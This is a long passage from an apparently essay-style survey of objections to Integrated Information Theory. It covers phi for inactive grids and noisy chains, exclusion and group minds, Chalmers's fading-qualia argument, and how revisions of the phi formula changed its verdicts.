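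In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch contrast IIT with panpsychism because IIT denies that things like heaps of sand are conscious. This selectivity is not a fault in itself, since any theory of which things are conscious must exclude some. Aaronson's complaint is persuasive because the systems that IIT classes differently seem so alike.

Griffith proposes treating high phi as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. IIT would then no longer imply that the grid is conscious, but a system's wiring would still affect whether it could be. Aaronson notes that under this proposal, a brain simulated on a two-dimensional array of gates might be conscious, while the same simulation on a Turing machine with a one-dimensional tape could not be. He finds that bizarre too, but says he could accept it if IIT had enough successes elsewhere.

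### Felt space from a row of units

Five years after the exchange, Haun and Tononi (2019) turned the blank-wall argument into a detailed model. *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* begins with what makes a visual scene feel extended. In the night sky, for example, we can pick out spots of any size. Any spot lies inside larger ones and contains smaller ones. Two overlapping spots share a region that is itself a spot, and together they make up a larger spot.

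Haun and Tononi then look for the same pattern in the causes and effects inside a small network. Its eight units, A to H, stand in a row, so the example is a line rather than a grid. Each unit has a connection of strength 1 to itself and of strength ¼ to and from each neighbour. All eight are OFF. Of the 255 possible groups of units, 133 specify a cause and an effect that every cut would change, and nearly all of these groups consist of units that are next to each other or nearly so. The group C, D, E, for example, has its cause and its effect on those same three units. It overlaps with the group D, E, F, and both their overlap (D, E) and their union (C, D, E, F) are also groups of this kind. The groups therefore fit together as spots do. When Haun and Tononi rewired the units roughly at random, even more groups (153) specified causes and effects, but none of them fitted together in this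 way.

They argue that the same reasoning extends to a flat grid, where the groups become patches and the resulting space has two dimensions. Many areas at the back of the cortex have this kind of wiring, and damage to them can make part of a person's visual space disappear, often without the person noticing. The account also predicts that changing the connections should distort felt space even if neural activity stays the same. In a first test, volunteers repeatedly saw points flash together at two positions, which should strengthen the connections between the corresponding neurons. Afterwards, points that were further apart looked closer together than before.

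This is some evidence that lateral connections shape the space we see. A functionalist can accept it, since new connections would also change how the brain estimates distances. *Of maps and grids* (2021) addresses that view by describing two systems that can both turn an eye towards a bright dot, though only one of them is a grid. Knowing how each system does this doesn't explain why we experience the dot as part of an extended field, but the functionalist can reply that moving an eye is a tiny part of what people do with space.

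Answering Aaronson's question about the rope for this model requires the row's overall phi, which Haun and Tononi don't calculate because they are interested in the quality of experience, not its quantity. They say that the row can be considered on its own or as part of a larger grid. By the 2023 formula, the row on its own is not a single complex. With its neighbours OFF, an OFF unit is certain to stay OFF, while an ON unit stays ON with a probability of 0.8, so a single unit has a system phi of about 0.61 ibits. The neighbours have much less influence. One ON neighbour turns an OFF unit ON with a probability of only 0.004, so cutting the row in half lowers the probability of its next state from 1 to 0.996, a loss of less than 0.006 ibits. Because each unit's phi is about a hundred times the row's, exclusion divides the row into eight separate complexes.

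So the 133 groups can belong to one experience only if the row is part of some larger complex. Under IIT, a line can then give rise to felt space inside a brain even though a line alone is not conscious. This is consistent, but the line alone is then ruled out solely on grounds of integration, as Aaronson said. Replacing the row with a flat grid of the same units doesn't obviously help. A grid has more connections across its middle, but the cause side of the formula shrinks as noisy units are added.

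### Felt time from a directed chain

Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) argue in *Why does time feel the way it does?* that a row of units can also account for the feeling that time passes. When we hear a melody, we still experience the last few notes, with the newest as "now" and the others as receding. They model this with a chain of seven units whose states are set by a separate delay line. Sounds enter the delay line at one end and move along one place about every 30 milliseconds, so the chain's state at any moment records the last 210 milliseconds or so.

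The connections are stronger in one direction, with each unit linked at strength 0.6 to the neighbour on its "then" side, 0.1 to the neighbour on its "now" side and 0.3 to itself. As a result, the causes and effects of a group no longer coincide. The group of the third to sixth units has its cause on the fourth to sixth and its effect on the third to fifth, so it points away from now. Of the 127 possible groups, 79 specify causes and effects, and Comolatti and colleagues argue that the way these overlap corresponds to how moments follow one another in experience.

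The directed chain as a whole has system phi because weak links run back along it. Without them, it would be a feedforward network, which has zero system phi under the theory. Comolatti and colleagues also assume that the chain is part of a larger complex. In that case, even a strictly one-way chain could contribute to an experience if its signals returned through other areas, just as a feedforward hearing implant could be part of a larger loop.

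Neither point changes the conclusion about an isolated line. Links of strength 0.1 are enough to make system phi positive, but they are so weak that cutting the chain makes little difference. The chain can still be a complex only if its system phi is higher than that of its own units.

### Grids in which every gate is OFF

In both models, an experience corresponds to the causes and effects that a network specifies in its present state, whether or not its units are active. Haun and Tononi use this to explain why a dark sky still looks extended when the neurons concerned are hardly firing. Those neurons are inactive but not inactivated, since they could still fire. For the same reason, a grid of XOR gates that are all at 0, and will stay at 0 forever, can count as conscious.

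Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, objects that this makes consciousness depend on what could happen, and that it's unclear what "could" means. If a light-sensitive diode sits in a closed box, does its consciousness depend on whether the box could collapse and let light in? The 2023 theory counts only changes to the system's own units, so the box is irrelevant. This removes the ambiguity but doesn't explain why states that a grid will never enter should affect what it experiences now.

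In *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, Pruss (2024) looks for an inactive system that is even harder to believe is conscious. He thinks the XOR grid at least gives the impression that every part affects the rest. So he describes two layers of N × N units, where each unit in the upper layer is the OR of the unit below it and that unit's neighbours. The lower layer is all 0, and there is no feedback. He sketches a proof that Aaronson's version of phi is still at least proportional to N. He also imagines people on an enormous grid, each counting how many of their four neighbours are smiling. The grid would become conscious, and by exclusion every person on it would lose consciousness.

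Pruss's examples count only against the old formula. Since 2014 a one-way system has scored zero, and both examples are one-way, because the upper layer doesn't affect the lower one and the counting doesn't affect who smiles. If people's counts determined whether they smiled, there would be loops, and the result would depend on whether the grid's system phi exceeded a brain's.

Under the 2026 revision, the error-free XOR grid has zero phi. Even the noisy row that Haun and Tononi used has zero phi, because its noise can't turn a unit ON when the unit and its neighbours are all OFF. But if each gate had a small chance of turning ON by itself, an inactive grid could again have positive phi.

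### High phi as a minimal experience

In April 2026, Barrett and colleagues argued that the whole debate rests on a misunderstanding. They accept that an inactive grid's phi grows without limit as one adds gates, but deny that this makes the grid highly conscious. They propose describing a system's overall state of consciousness by at least three quantities: its average phi over time, how much its causes and effects vary over time, and how complex their structure is. An inactive grid scores high only on the first. Its experience never changes and consists of an empty space with no feeling of time. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the grid has a minimal experience, however large it is.

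(They call these systems "expander grids", by which they mean grids where each gate connects to its nearest neighbours. These are not expanders in the mathematical sense. The left half of a grid of 10,000 gates feeds only 2 percent more gates than it contains, and in a grid of a million gates only 0.2 percent more, whereas an expander needs a fixed percentage at every size. This is why a grid's phi grows with √n and not with n.)

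The proposal rightly separates the amount of phi from the kinds of things an experience contains. A grid that experiences only empty space has no pain, thoughts or sense of self. One of Aaronson's readers asked whether Tononi would rather see a grid or a living cerebellum destroyed. Will answered similarly that what matters morally may be whether something can suffer, not whether it can experience a blank wall.

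But the claim that nothing changes supports Barrett and colleagues' argument less than they suggest. They write that the grid would have an experience when it was first assembled and no others while it stayed inactive. In Comolatti and colleagues' account of the theory, a network specifies its causes and effects anew at each moment, and when these stay the same, so does the experience. An inactive grid would then go on experiencing empty space for as long as it existed. Variation over time measures how much one experience differs from the next, not how much each contains.

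The experience is also probably not minimal by the theory's own standards. Haun and Tononi insist that empty space is extraordinarily rich. Their eight OFF units alone have more than 870,000 relations among groups of three. Barrett and colleagues call the same structure simple because it is so uniform. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the 2023 theory adds up the distinctions and relations to get the quantity of consciousness, and uniformity doesn't reduce the total. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that IIT equates phi with this quantity, so they are proposing a change to the theory, though they present it as a correction of its critics.

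The change leaves the average phi without a clear meaning. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it measures the "intensity" of consciousness. *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, an article in Scientific American, had already asked what IIT's supporters could mean by an "amount" of consciousness. It can't be the number of experiences, and it can't be intensity in the sense of loudness, as when someone turns up a radio, because nobody thinks that a grid hears sounds ten times louder than we do. If intensity means something else, that meaning has to explain how an experience of empty space could become more intense without limit.

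Someone could also switch the grid on and feed it random signals, so that its states vary from moment to moment. They could make some of its connections irregular, so that its structure is no longer uniform. The grid would then score high on all three proposed quantities while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Barrett and colleagues could add further requirements, and they say that the theory does not yet account for self-awareness or suffering. But their reply to Aaronson depends on the grid being inactive and regular, and his objection requires neither condition.

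## Small changes that reverse the verdict

A line and a square grid of the same gates differ in many connections at once. One can also change a network gradually to find the step at which IIT's answer changes.

### One connection back

In a pair of noisy units, B copies A with a reliability of 0.75. A has no input, so its two possible next states are equally likely. The pair is feedforward and has a system phi of zero. If A also copies B with a reliability of r, then setting r to 0.5 is equivalent to having no connection from B to A, because A's two next states are still equally likely. Raising r above 0.5 adds a weak return connection and then strengthens it.

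Suppose both units are ON. The probability that both will be ON at the next step is 0.75r. While r is below 0.75, the weakest cut severs the return connection. This makes A a coin toss again and lowers the probability to 0.375. The loss is

0.75r × log₂(2r)

and the calculation for the past gives the same number.

| Reliability of the return connection (r) | System phi of the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
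| 0.51 | 0.011 ibits |
| 0.60 | 0.118 ibits |
| 0.74 | 0.314 ibits |
| 0.75 | 0.658 ibits |
| 0.76 | 0.333 ibits |

These values are the same under the 2023 formula and the 2026 revision. Phi rises gradually from zero, but it doubles at exactly 0.75 and then drops back. At that point both connections are equally strong, so all three cuts tie, and the tie-breaking rule selects the one that severs both. The spike is an artifact of that rule. In larger networks, phi can also jump when the cut with the lowest ratio changes from one that severs few possible connections to one that severs many.

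Neither unit takes input from itself, so neither has any integrated information alone, and the pair becomes a complex, and therefore conscious according to the theory, as soon as r exceeds 0.5. It has hardly any consciousness at first. At r = 0.51, each unit specifies a distinction of only about 0.015 ibits. Any quantity that can be zero has a sharp boundary between zero and more than zero, so this one seems harmless. But it means that the "perfect" zombie Tononi and Koch describe must have no stray influence at all from later layers to earlier ones.

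The result is different if A has a memory of its own. Suppose A copies B with probability w and otherwise copies itself, and noise flips a quarter of the results. At w = 0, A alone scores 0.44 ibits on the 2023 formula and the pair scores zero. As w grows, A's score falls and the pair's score rises. The pair has positive phi as soon as w exceeds zero, but exclusion keeps it from being conscious while A scores higher. The scores cross at roughly 0.15 ibits, when w is a little over one half. Both scores change continuously there, but the complex switches abruptly from A alone to the pair.

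*Consciousness* contains a larger example, calculated with the 2014 formula. Tononi and Koch simulate a set of connected "cortical areas" and weaken the connections by adding noise. The Φ of the whole set falls from 10.56 to 3.22 at a noise level of 0.3. At 0.48, it falls to 0.03, and the set breaks into five small complexes with a Φ of 0.19 each.

### Joining two brains

About 200 million fibres connect the two hemispheres of the human brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if the traffic through these fibres fell steadily, at some point a minimal further drop would split one mind into two.

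In a note, they describe the reverse case, in which someone directly connects the brains of two people who are talking, then keeps strengthening the link. Once the phi of the joined brains exceeds that of each brain alone, both minds disappear and a single "Über-mind" replaces them.

Suppose, for illustration, that each brain has a phi of 100. The theory counts two people if the joined system has a phi of 99, but only one if a few more fibres raise it to 101. Those fibres slightly alter the firing of some neurons, so both bodies go on talking and moving almost exactly as before.

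How much the quantity of consciousness changes depends on the version of the theory. In the 2014 version, a single number both identified the complex and measured its consciousness, so the new mind would have about as much consciousness as each of the two minds it replaced. In the 2023 version, only system phi has to match at the crossing point. Structure phi can differ greatly, as it did for the two coin counters that both had a system phi of 2 ibits. The joined brains also contain many more groups of units that could specify causes and effects, so the new mind might have far more consciousness than its two predecessors combined.

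According to Barrett and colleagues, the borders of complexes shift constantly as a system's state changes. Within one brain, each new complex would usually share most of its neurons with the previous one, and the person would presumably continue to exist. The joined brains are a harder case because about half of the new complex is new to each person.

### Objections from group minds

In *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts*, Schwitzgebel (2012) argues that exclusion replaces one set of strange consequences with another. He imagines a tiny conscious organism becoming part of someone's brain. On his reading, the person would suddenly lose consciousness but still behave normally and claim to be conscious.

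This doesn't follow from the current procedure. If the organism scores higher than every set that includes it, it is a complex, but the rest of the brain can still form another complex. If the brain with the organism in it scores higher, the organism loses its separate consciousness and the person keeps theirs. Cerullo repeats the example with the brain and organism together as the highest-scoring set, but that set is only the old complex with a few extra units.

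Schwitzgebel's other example is a California election with eight million voters and some 25 ballot questions. He suggests that the count might integrate enough information to make the voters unconscious. But votes flow only from voters to totals, so under the later versions of the theory the count has no phi unless the totals also affect the voters. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?*, a report on a workshop in New York, describes a better case. If the participants communicated so obsessively that the group's phi exceeded their own, the group would become conscious and they would become zombies.

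Schwitzgebel thinks most materialists accept the principle behind these examples, that beings broadly similar in behaviour, self-reports, functional sophistication and evolutionary history shouldn't differ radically in whether they are conscious. Integrated information theory violates this principle in the case of the joined brains. The two people just before the last fibres are added and the two bodies just after are alike in all these respects, but the theory implies that only the people have minds of their own.

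Tononi defended exclusion partly by appealing to Occam's razor, since positing a third mind when two people talk seems superfluous. Schwitzgebel asks whether a hydrogen atom is also superfluous once we have accepted its proton and its electron. Occam's razor can't settle the matter without an account of which wholes count as additional things.

### Whether consciousness depends on the surroundings

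Mørch (2019) develops a related objection in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*. A person's height is intrinsic because it doesn't depend on other things except through their causal effects on the person. Being the tallest person in the room is extrinsic, because someone can lose that status when a taller person walks in. Consciousness seems intrinsic, like height, but IIT requires a complex to have the highest phi of all overlapping sets, which is an extrinsic property like being the tallest.

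In her main example, ten brains form a grid whose phi is much lower than that of each brain. Engineers keep adding brains at the edges. Each brain's phi stays the same while the grid's slowly increases, until perhaps the trillionth brain raises the grid's phi above that of every individual brain. Everyone in the grid then loses their individual consciousness at once, including people so far away that the new brain has not yet affected them.

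Tononi told Mørch that if the connections are noisy, adding elements beyond a certain size no longer raises phi. This may well prevent the case from arising with real brains. Mørch answers that a noiseless grid is still possible in principle, and that even a noisy grid might overtake simpler conscious elements.

Dropping exclusion would not make phi itself intrinsic. For example, an OR unit might be ON and take input from itself and another unit. If the other unit is OFF, the OR unit's next state depends on its own present state, so on its own it scores 1 ibit under the 2023 formula. If the other unit is ON, the OR unit will be ON next whatever its own present state, so it scores zero. The OR unit goes from ON to ON in both cases, but whether it counts as conscious depends on its neighbour. Mørch credits Tononi with pointing out this kind of dependence.

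IIT's axioms call experience intrinsic, which seems to contradict the theory's implication that matter outside a system can affect whether the system is conscious. In 2026, Barrett and colleagues replied that the axiom means only that consciousness is independent of any outside observer's point of view. They present this as an answer to Mørch, but she had already proposed a similar reading, on which an experience exists "for itself", and had concluded that there was no contradiction. The reply makes the theory consistent but doesn't address her objection, which is that events elsewhere seem unable to end someone's consciousness without affecting their brain.

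Mørch defends IIT by arguing that its rivals have the same problem. If a global workspace makes a brain conscious, removing one neuron usually leaves a slightly smaller workspace, so each brain contains many overlapping ones. A workspace theorist can accept many overlapping minds, or say that only the largest workspace is conscious, which makes consciousness extrinsic again. The remaining option, which Mørch thinks may suit IIT best, is to deny that more basic properties make up consciousness. She proposes that tiny conscious parts fuse into one mind when a system's phi reaches a maximum, which requires a new fundamental law that physics might never detect.

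Exclusion also needs a rule for ties. If the joined brains score exactly the same as one of the brains alone, the current procedure discards both candidates, and smaller complexes replace that person's mind. Mørch finds rules of this kind arbitrary. An exact tie between brains would be very unlikely, so her objection mainly weakens the claim that the axioms alone determine the procedure.

### Chalmers's fading and dancing qualia

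Joining brains changes which neurons belong together. A different series of small changes replaces the parts of a person's brain while keeping their behaviour exactly the same.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers uses such a series to argue that a system's functional organisation determines its experience. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. He specifies a functional organisation by listing a system's components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and inputs, in enough detail to determine how the system is disposed to behave.

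Suppose a silicon system called Robot has the same organisation as a person but no experience. Surgeons turn the person into Robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same local job. Meanwhile, the person is at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms, and has a headache.

If Robot is not conscious, experience has to disappear somewhere along the way. If it vanishes when a single chip goes in, nature has a sudden break unlike anything in the known fundamental laws, and Chalmers thinks any point for that break would be arbitrary. If it fades, an intermediate person, Joe, sees only a tepid pink but says and judges that the uniforms are bright red. Joe reasons perfectly but is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that experience would not fade and that Robot is conscious.

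The fading argument doesn't rule out that Robot sees blue where the person saw red, so Chalmers adds a second argument, which he considers more powerful. If their experiences differ that much, two stages in the series from the person to Robot must differ noticeably in experience but in no more than a tenth of the brain. Surgeons could install the silicon circuit from the later stage beside the person's own neurons, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again, but the person would never notice.

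### Adapting the argument to IIT

In their original form, neuron-replacement arguments do not count against IIT, because a chip wired like the neuron it replaces leaves phi unchanged, provided that the chip counts as a single unit. The arguments challenge IIT when the replacements preserve behaviour but change the causal structure, as in Shanahan's version, which moves the replaced neurons to an external computer.

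Cerullo's version replaces the neurons with tiny machines that act on their neighbours, but a feedforward program on a distant computer does the calculations and sends them the results by radio. He says IIT gives this hybrid a phi of zero.

This conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. If the machines send their neighbours' signals to the program and then act on its answers, influence can still travel in loops through the program, as it could through a feedforward implant. Integrated information is guaranteed to be zero only when the entire brain has been unfolded. At intermediate stages, the remaining neurons also have loops among themselves.

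The theory allows a person to lose some experience gradually and some suddenly, although Shanahan reads Tononi and Koch as committed to gradual fading. As neurons leave the complex, the distinctions that involve them disappear. Each unit belongs to just over half of all possible groups in a network, so structure phi could fall steeply even while system phi changed little. At some steps, a different set of units might become the complex, or the complex might split into islands, as in the noise simulation. The course of the loss would also depend on the order in which the surgeons replaced the neurons.

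Gradual changes can produce a sudden one when a rule selects a maximum, a possibility Chalmers overlooks when he says that continuous changes can't combine to produce a discontinuous one. If one peak in a mountain range slowly rises past another, the location of the highest point jumps between them, even though the ground moves only gradually. Exclusion produces sudden changes in the same way, so the switching point isn't an unexplained break at 25 or 50 percent. Tononi and Koch observe that physics also has laws that rely on a maximum or minimum, such as the principle of least action. Exclusion explains why the switch happens, but it doesn't make it easier to believe that one neuron could end a person's experience.

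### The unchanged reports

The remaining neurons receive the same signals as before and fire in the same way, so the person still sincerely says that the uniforms are bright red. IIT must hold that this report can be false. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* treats the result as a "radical dissociation between experience and cognition".

Cerullo thinks the person would be aware of the fading but unable to report it. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a similar case, in which a patient wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not form this new belief, because every brain process that could carry it is going on just as before. His reply applies to the adapted case too, at least for beliefs that depend on the activity of the remaining neurons. IIT would then imply that people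 could lose most of their experience without suspecting it.

Tononi and Koch don't discuss Joe in *Consciousness*, but they accept a somewhat similar case, in which the colour neurons in someone's cortex keep firing while a drug or device blocks their signals to other areas. According to IIT, the person stops experiencing colour. Tononi and Koch add that the person would not even understand what was missing, as has happened to a patient with brain damage. Chalmers would answer that something has gone wrong with these people's thinking, as he says of patients who deny that they are blind. Unlike the person with blocked colour neurons, Joe can tell people the colour of an apple, and nothing is wrong with his reasoning.

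Schwitzgebel (2010) replies more directly in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. He thinks it isn't absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals from the back. Introspection is itself a brain process, and the surgeons have designed the replacement so that this process can't detect it. Anyone who already distrusts Robot's claims to be conscious also needs a reason to trust Joe's.

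Chalmers's reason is that Joe is conscious and rational, and such beings can generally judge their own experiences correctly. But we have learned this only from people with ordinary brains. A defender of IIT can say that judgements match experiences in ordinary brains because the same neurons are involved in both, and that the surgery breaks this link. This reply is consistent, but it makes the accuracy of our judgements depend on a physical arrangement that we could never detect through those judgements. IIT's defenders would also still have to explain why judgements and experiences match so well in ordinary people, which was the weak point in their answer to Herzog and colleagues.

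Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, appeals instead to vagueness. Just as there may be no fact about exactly when a man becomes bald, there may be no fact about whether some of the intermediate people are conscious. He also has to assume that conscious brain activity has a holistic structure, which he regards as the greatest weakness of his reply. Proponents of IIT would readily accept something like this assumption, since phi belongs to a whole system. But they can't appeal to vagueness, because in IIT an exact calculation determines at every stage which units form a complex.

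## Whether the line drawn by phi is arbitrary or principled

IIT gives an exact answer at every step of a gradual change, but an exact line can still be arbitrary. Critics who call the line arbitrary may mean that it matches no difference in behaviour, that it matches no difference that seems to matter to experience, that the formula could easily have been different, or that the boundary falls at an exact point for no reason. A good answer to one of these objections may not answer the others.

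Albantakis and colleagues set a high standard for the theory when they write that the amount of existence a system has for itself "must be observer-independent and cannot be arbitrary". A quantity that is identical to experience can't include arbitrary choices, whereas a doctor's scale for grading comas can include some and still be useful.

### Systems that behave alike

The feedforward copies and the relabelled circuits behave like their originals, yet IIT classes them differently. Physics also distinguishes between things that behave alike in most circumstances. For example, a solid ball and a hollow one can have the same size and weight, but the solid one rolls down a slope faster.

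Some interventions also reveal differences in phi. When every unit is ON, Tanabe's ring of three copiers and his network with a self-copying unit have the same probability of moving to any given next state. But if an experimenter turns the self-copying unit OFF, that unit will probably still be OFF at the next step. In the ring, turning a unit OFF will probably turn its neighbour OFF instead. Phi therefore reflects a physical difference between the networks, even where ordinary use would never reveal it.

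Unlike a ball's hollowness, which explains how it rolls, phi explains nothing further about what a network will do, because the transition table already gives the probability of every next state, and phi is calculated from that table. Hanson and Walker argued in 2019 that evolution therefore can't select for phi as such, since the same computation can run with or without it. Evolution could still select for something that usually accompanies phi, such as economy of parts. But phi is meant to explain experience, so the objection about behaviour has little force unless the line phi draws also fails to match anything relevant to experience.

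### Why influence has to run both ways

IIT requires loops because a part belongs to a whole only if it both affects the rest and is affected by it, which is also the reason Marshall and colleagues gave for directional cuts. Oizumi and colleagues point out that a one-way network fails this test at its first and last layers. Leaving out those two layers doesn't help, because the layers next to them then become the first and the last.

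It is less clear that experience itself supports the requirement. Albantakis and colleagues describe waking up and seeing a white wall, a bed and one's own body. The left side of the scene is not a separate experience from the right. But nothing in the scene shows each part acting on all the others. One could equally define a physical whole as a system in which no part is independent of the rest. A pair in which B copies A would then count as a whole.

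Tononi once accepted something close to this weaker test. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) explains integration using the example of a digital camera. The camera's million photodiodes have 2^1,000,000 possible states, but they don't interact, so the camera would work just as well if its chip were cut into single photodiodes. The example rules out systems whose parts don't influence each other, but not systems in which influence runs only one way. The paper reports that feedforward networks can generate high phi, although inefficiently.

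Hanson and Walker object that every component would have to experience the integration individually, which a single bit can't do because it can't detect where its input came from. This objection doesn't affect IIT because the theory attributes the experience to the whole complex, not to each component.

The need for two-way influence also doesn't explain all of IIT's classifications. A straight row of XOR gates contains many loops, and so do two brains that haven't been joined. In those cases, exclusion determines the classification. Albantakis and colleagues support exclusion with the same waking scene, in which the viewer experiences the whole view in front of them, not just its left half, and doesn't experience the wall behind their head. They add a principle that "what exists is what exists the most". The scene suggests that an experience has a boundary, but it doesn't show that the same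 brain contains no smaller experience, because the person couldn't notice an experience that belonged only to part of their cortex.

Defenders of exclusion have offered reasons for it, so Cerullo's claim that it has no justification at all is too strong. But those reasons are not enough to establish the rule, so the complaint that the lines IIT draws match nothing relevant to experience is more convincing against exclusion than against the requirement of feedback.

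### How much of the formula the axioms settle

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argue that if phi is a fundamental quantity like mass or charge, its formula must fit the axioms better than any other and give a value for every physical system.

The strongest support for the first condition is a proof in *A measure for intrinsic information* (Barbosa and colleagues, 2020) about how to measure the difference between two sets of probabilities. According to Mayner and colleagues, the measure now used in IIT, p × log₂(p / q), is the only one with a certain set of properties that the theory's postulates motivate.

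The choice of measure makes a large difference. Suppose n units are all ON, and each copies another unit with a reliability of 0.75. The probability that all are ON in the next state is 0.75ⁿ, compared with ½ⁿ by chance. The 2008 version used relative entropy, which averages the logarithm over every possible next state instead of selecting one.

| Number of units | Current measure | Relative entropy |
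|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.439 | 0.189 |
| 4 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| 10 | 0.329 | 1.887 |

Ten units carry ten times as much information as one unit under relative entropy, but less than one unit does under the current measure, because the probability is spread over so many states that no single state is likely. Marshall and colleagues call this dilution. They argue that a system has to specify one state, so its information shouldn't be measured as an average over many. Someone who accepts that argument has a reason to prefer the current measure.

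*Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) notes that versions of IIT differ mainly in the measure of difference and in the "partial system" with which they compare the whole. The proof concerns only the measure of difference, but the line between networks with and without feedback depends on the partial system, because one-way networks score zero only if a cut may sever connections in a single direction. Hanson and Walker therefore say that directional cuts build the need for feedback into the mathematics.

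Some of the remaining choices have reasons behind them. Marshall and colleagues divide a partition's loss by the number of possible connections it severs, and they prove that this number is the largest loss the partition could cause in any network. The ratio is therefore the fraction of the maximum possible loss that occurs. The rule for ties looks more like a convention. It picks the largest loss, although the principle that nothing exists more than the least it exists seems to favour the smallest.

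Other critics start with the axioms. The philosopher Tim Bayne argued in 2018 that some of them aren't self-evident truths about consciousness, and that the self-evident ones do too little to constrain a theory. Hanson and Walker concluded in 2023 that a few axioms about experience will always fit many different measures, so researchers would need experiments to choose among the measures. Barrett and colleagues don't contest the axioms, but they say that anyone who repairs the formula would still have to prove that no other formula fits the axioms. Nobody has proved this for the whole calculation.

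### Verdicts that changed between versions

The formula has in fact been otherwise. Here are the values that four versions give to three pairs of error-free units.

| Pair | 2008 | 2014 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B copies A, and something outside drives A | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An AND unit and an OR unit, both OFF | 0.585 bits | 0.0903, among other values | 0 | 0 |
| A and B copy each other, both ON | 2 bits | 1 | 2 ibits | 0 |

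The 2008 value for the AND/OR pair is easy to check. Both units can be OFF only if both were OFF before, so this state identifies the previous one with certainty. If a coin toss replaces each unit's input from the other, the OR unit being OFF still means it was OFF before, but the AND unit being OFF gives only a two-thirds probability that it was. The whole therefore gives log₂(1 / ⅔), or 0.585 bits, more information than the parts do separately.

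Each revision changed phi from positive to zero for one of these pairs. On the 2008 measure, whether phi was positive didn't depend on whether the network had feedback. If A keeps its own state instead of taking input from outside, the one-way pair has zero phi even on that measure, because A alone then gives as much information about the past as the pair does. The revisions also changed phi for larger examples, including Aaronson's repeated-row matrix, which lost nearly all of its phi.

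Revisions can also change what counts as a unit. Mayner and colleagues reconsider two units that each turn ON at the next step only if both are ON now, except that each has a probability p of doing the opposite. In an earlier analysis with p = 0.05, treating the two as one larger unit gave a higher phi than treating them as a pair. With the 2026 cap, the pair has the higher phi whenever p is below about 0.096, which includes the same units at p = 0.05.

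Revising a formula can be reasonable, and physicists have often done it, usually because measurements contradicted the old one. Mayner and colleagues say they made their revision mainly for a conceptual reason, to bring the mathematics closer to the postulates. No experiment had shown that error-free copiers are unconscious. The newest version may well express the postulates better than the older ones, but this history gives little reason to expect its results for small circuits to last.

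### Several values for one circuit

The "other values" of the AND/OR pair come from ties that the 2014 formula doesn't resolve. Under that formula, one finds the set of units whose past a given unit constrains most irreducibly, and likewise for the future. The AND unit, when OFF, constrains its own past, the OR unit's past and the past of both together by the same amount, ⅙. Later steps use both this amount and the probabilities for whichever set one picked. Hanson and Walker calculate the AND unit's contribution on its own. It is (⅓ + ½) × ⅙, or 5/36, if one picks both units for the cause and the effect, and (⅙ + ¼) × ⅙, or 5/72, if one picks only the AND unit.

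Hanson and Walker wrote a program that follows every such choice and applied it to ten published systems of two to five units. Only one, a pair of units that copy each other, had a single possible value of phi. Three could have either zero or positive phi. One of those, a three-unit part of a model of the yeast cell cycle, had 244 possible values between 0 and 0.83. Researchers had published a value of 0.09 and taken it as a sign that those three units form an integrated part of the cell's machinery.

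Theorists had proposed keeping the largest of the tied sets, keeping the smallest, adding up the tied values, or discarding all the tied sets. However, several sets can tie for largest or smallest. Hanson and Walker reject the last proposal partly because it gives the AND/OR pair a phi of zero, although they consider the pair "clearly integrated". The 2023 version of the theory later gave that pair a system phi of zero as well.

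They also argue that ties become more common as systems grow, but this argument depends on a counting mistake. They say there are at most n² ways to distribute n equal portions of probability over n states. With three portions and three states, there are already ten ways, not nine, and the number grows far faster than n². Their argument therefore doesn't show that a brain-sized system would have more ties.

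The later theory adds rules for tied states and tied partitions, so system phi has a unique value. This answers the objection as it applies to the borders of complexes. Hanson and Walker had predicted that any solution would need an addition of this kind, in the form of a further postulate.

### Physical systems without any value

A formula can also fail to give any value. Barrett and Mediano identified three ways in which this happens with the 2014 version.

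The 2014 formula uses the earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between states. That effort depends on how far apart the states are. For binary units, the distance can be the number of units that differ, but units with more values allow several distances. For example, (3, 4) is further from (0, 0) than (5, 0) is if we add up the changes in each unit (7 against 5), nearer if we take the largest single change (4 against 5), and equally far in a straight line (5 for both). The current measure compares two probabilities of the same state, so it needs no distance between states.

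The other two problems affect the later versions too. The calculation treats all of a system's states as equally likely beforehand. This works for a finite list of states, but a neuron's membrane voltage varies continuously and has no exact upper or lower limit. No probability distribution makes every value in an unlimited range equally likely.

The calculation also needs a transition table, which exists only if the present state determines the probabilities of the next. Barrett and Mediano give the example of a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step, with equal probability, and a unit that is ON whenever the number is above some threshold. If the number is just above the threshold, the unit has a one-half probability of being ON at the next step, but if the number is higher, the unit is certain to stay ON. The table therefore has no single entry for ON, because the unit's next state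 depends on its history as well as its present state. Brain activity has this kind of memory at many levels, from electrical recordings at the scalp down to the channels in a cell membrane. Because phi is the maximum over every possible level of description, it is undefined if even one level has memory.

Mayner and colleagues describe how to calculate a table for large units from the table of their smallest parts, which partly answers the objection. If the number in the example can take only ten values above the threshold and never exceeds the highest, weighting the ten equally gives a 0.95 probability of staying ON. With a hundred values, the probability is 0.995. But the method requires a finite set of smallest parts that have no memory themselves, and nobody has shown how to describe a brain that way. Barrett and colleagues still considered the problem unsolved in 2026.

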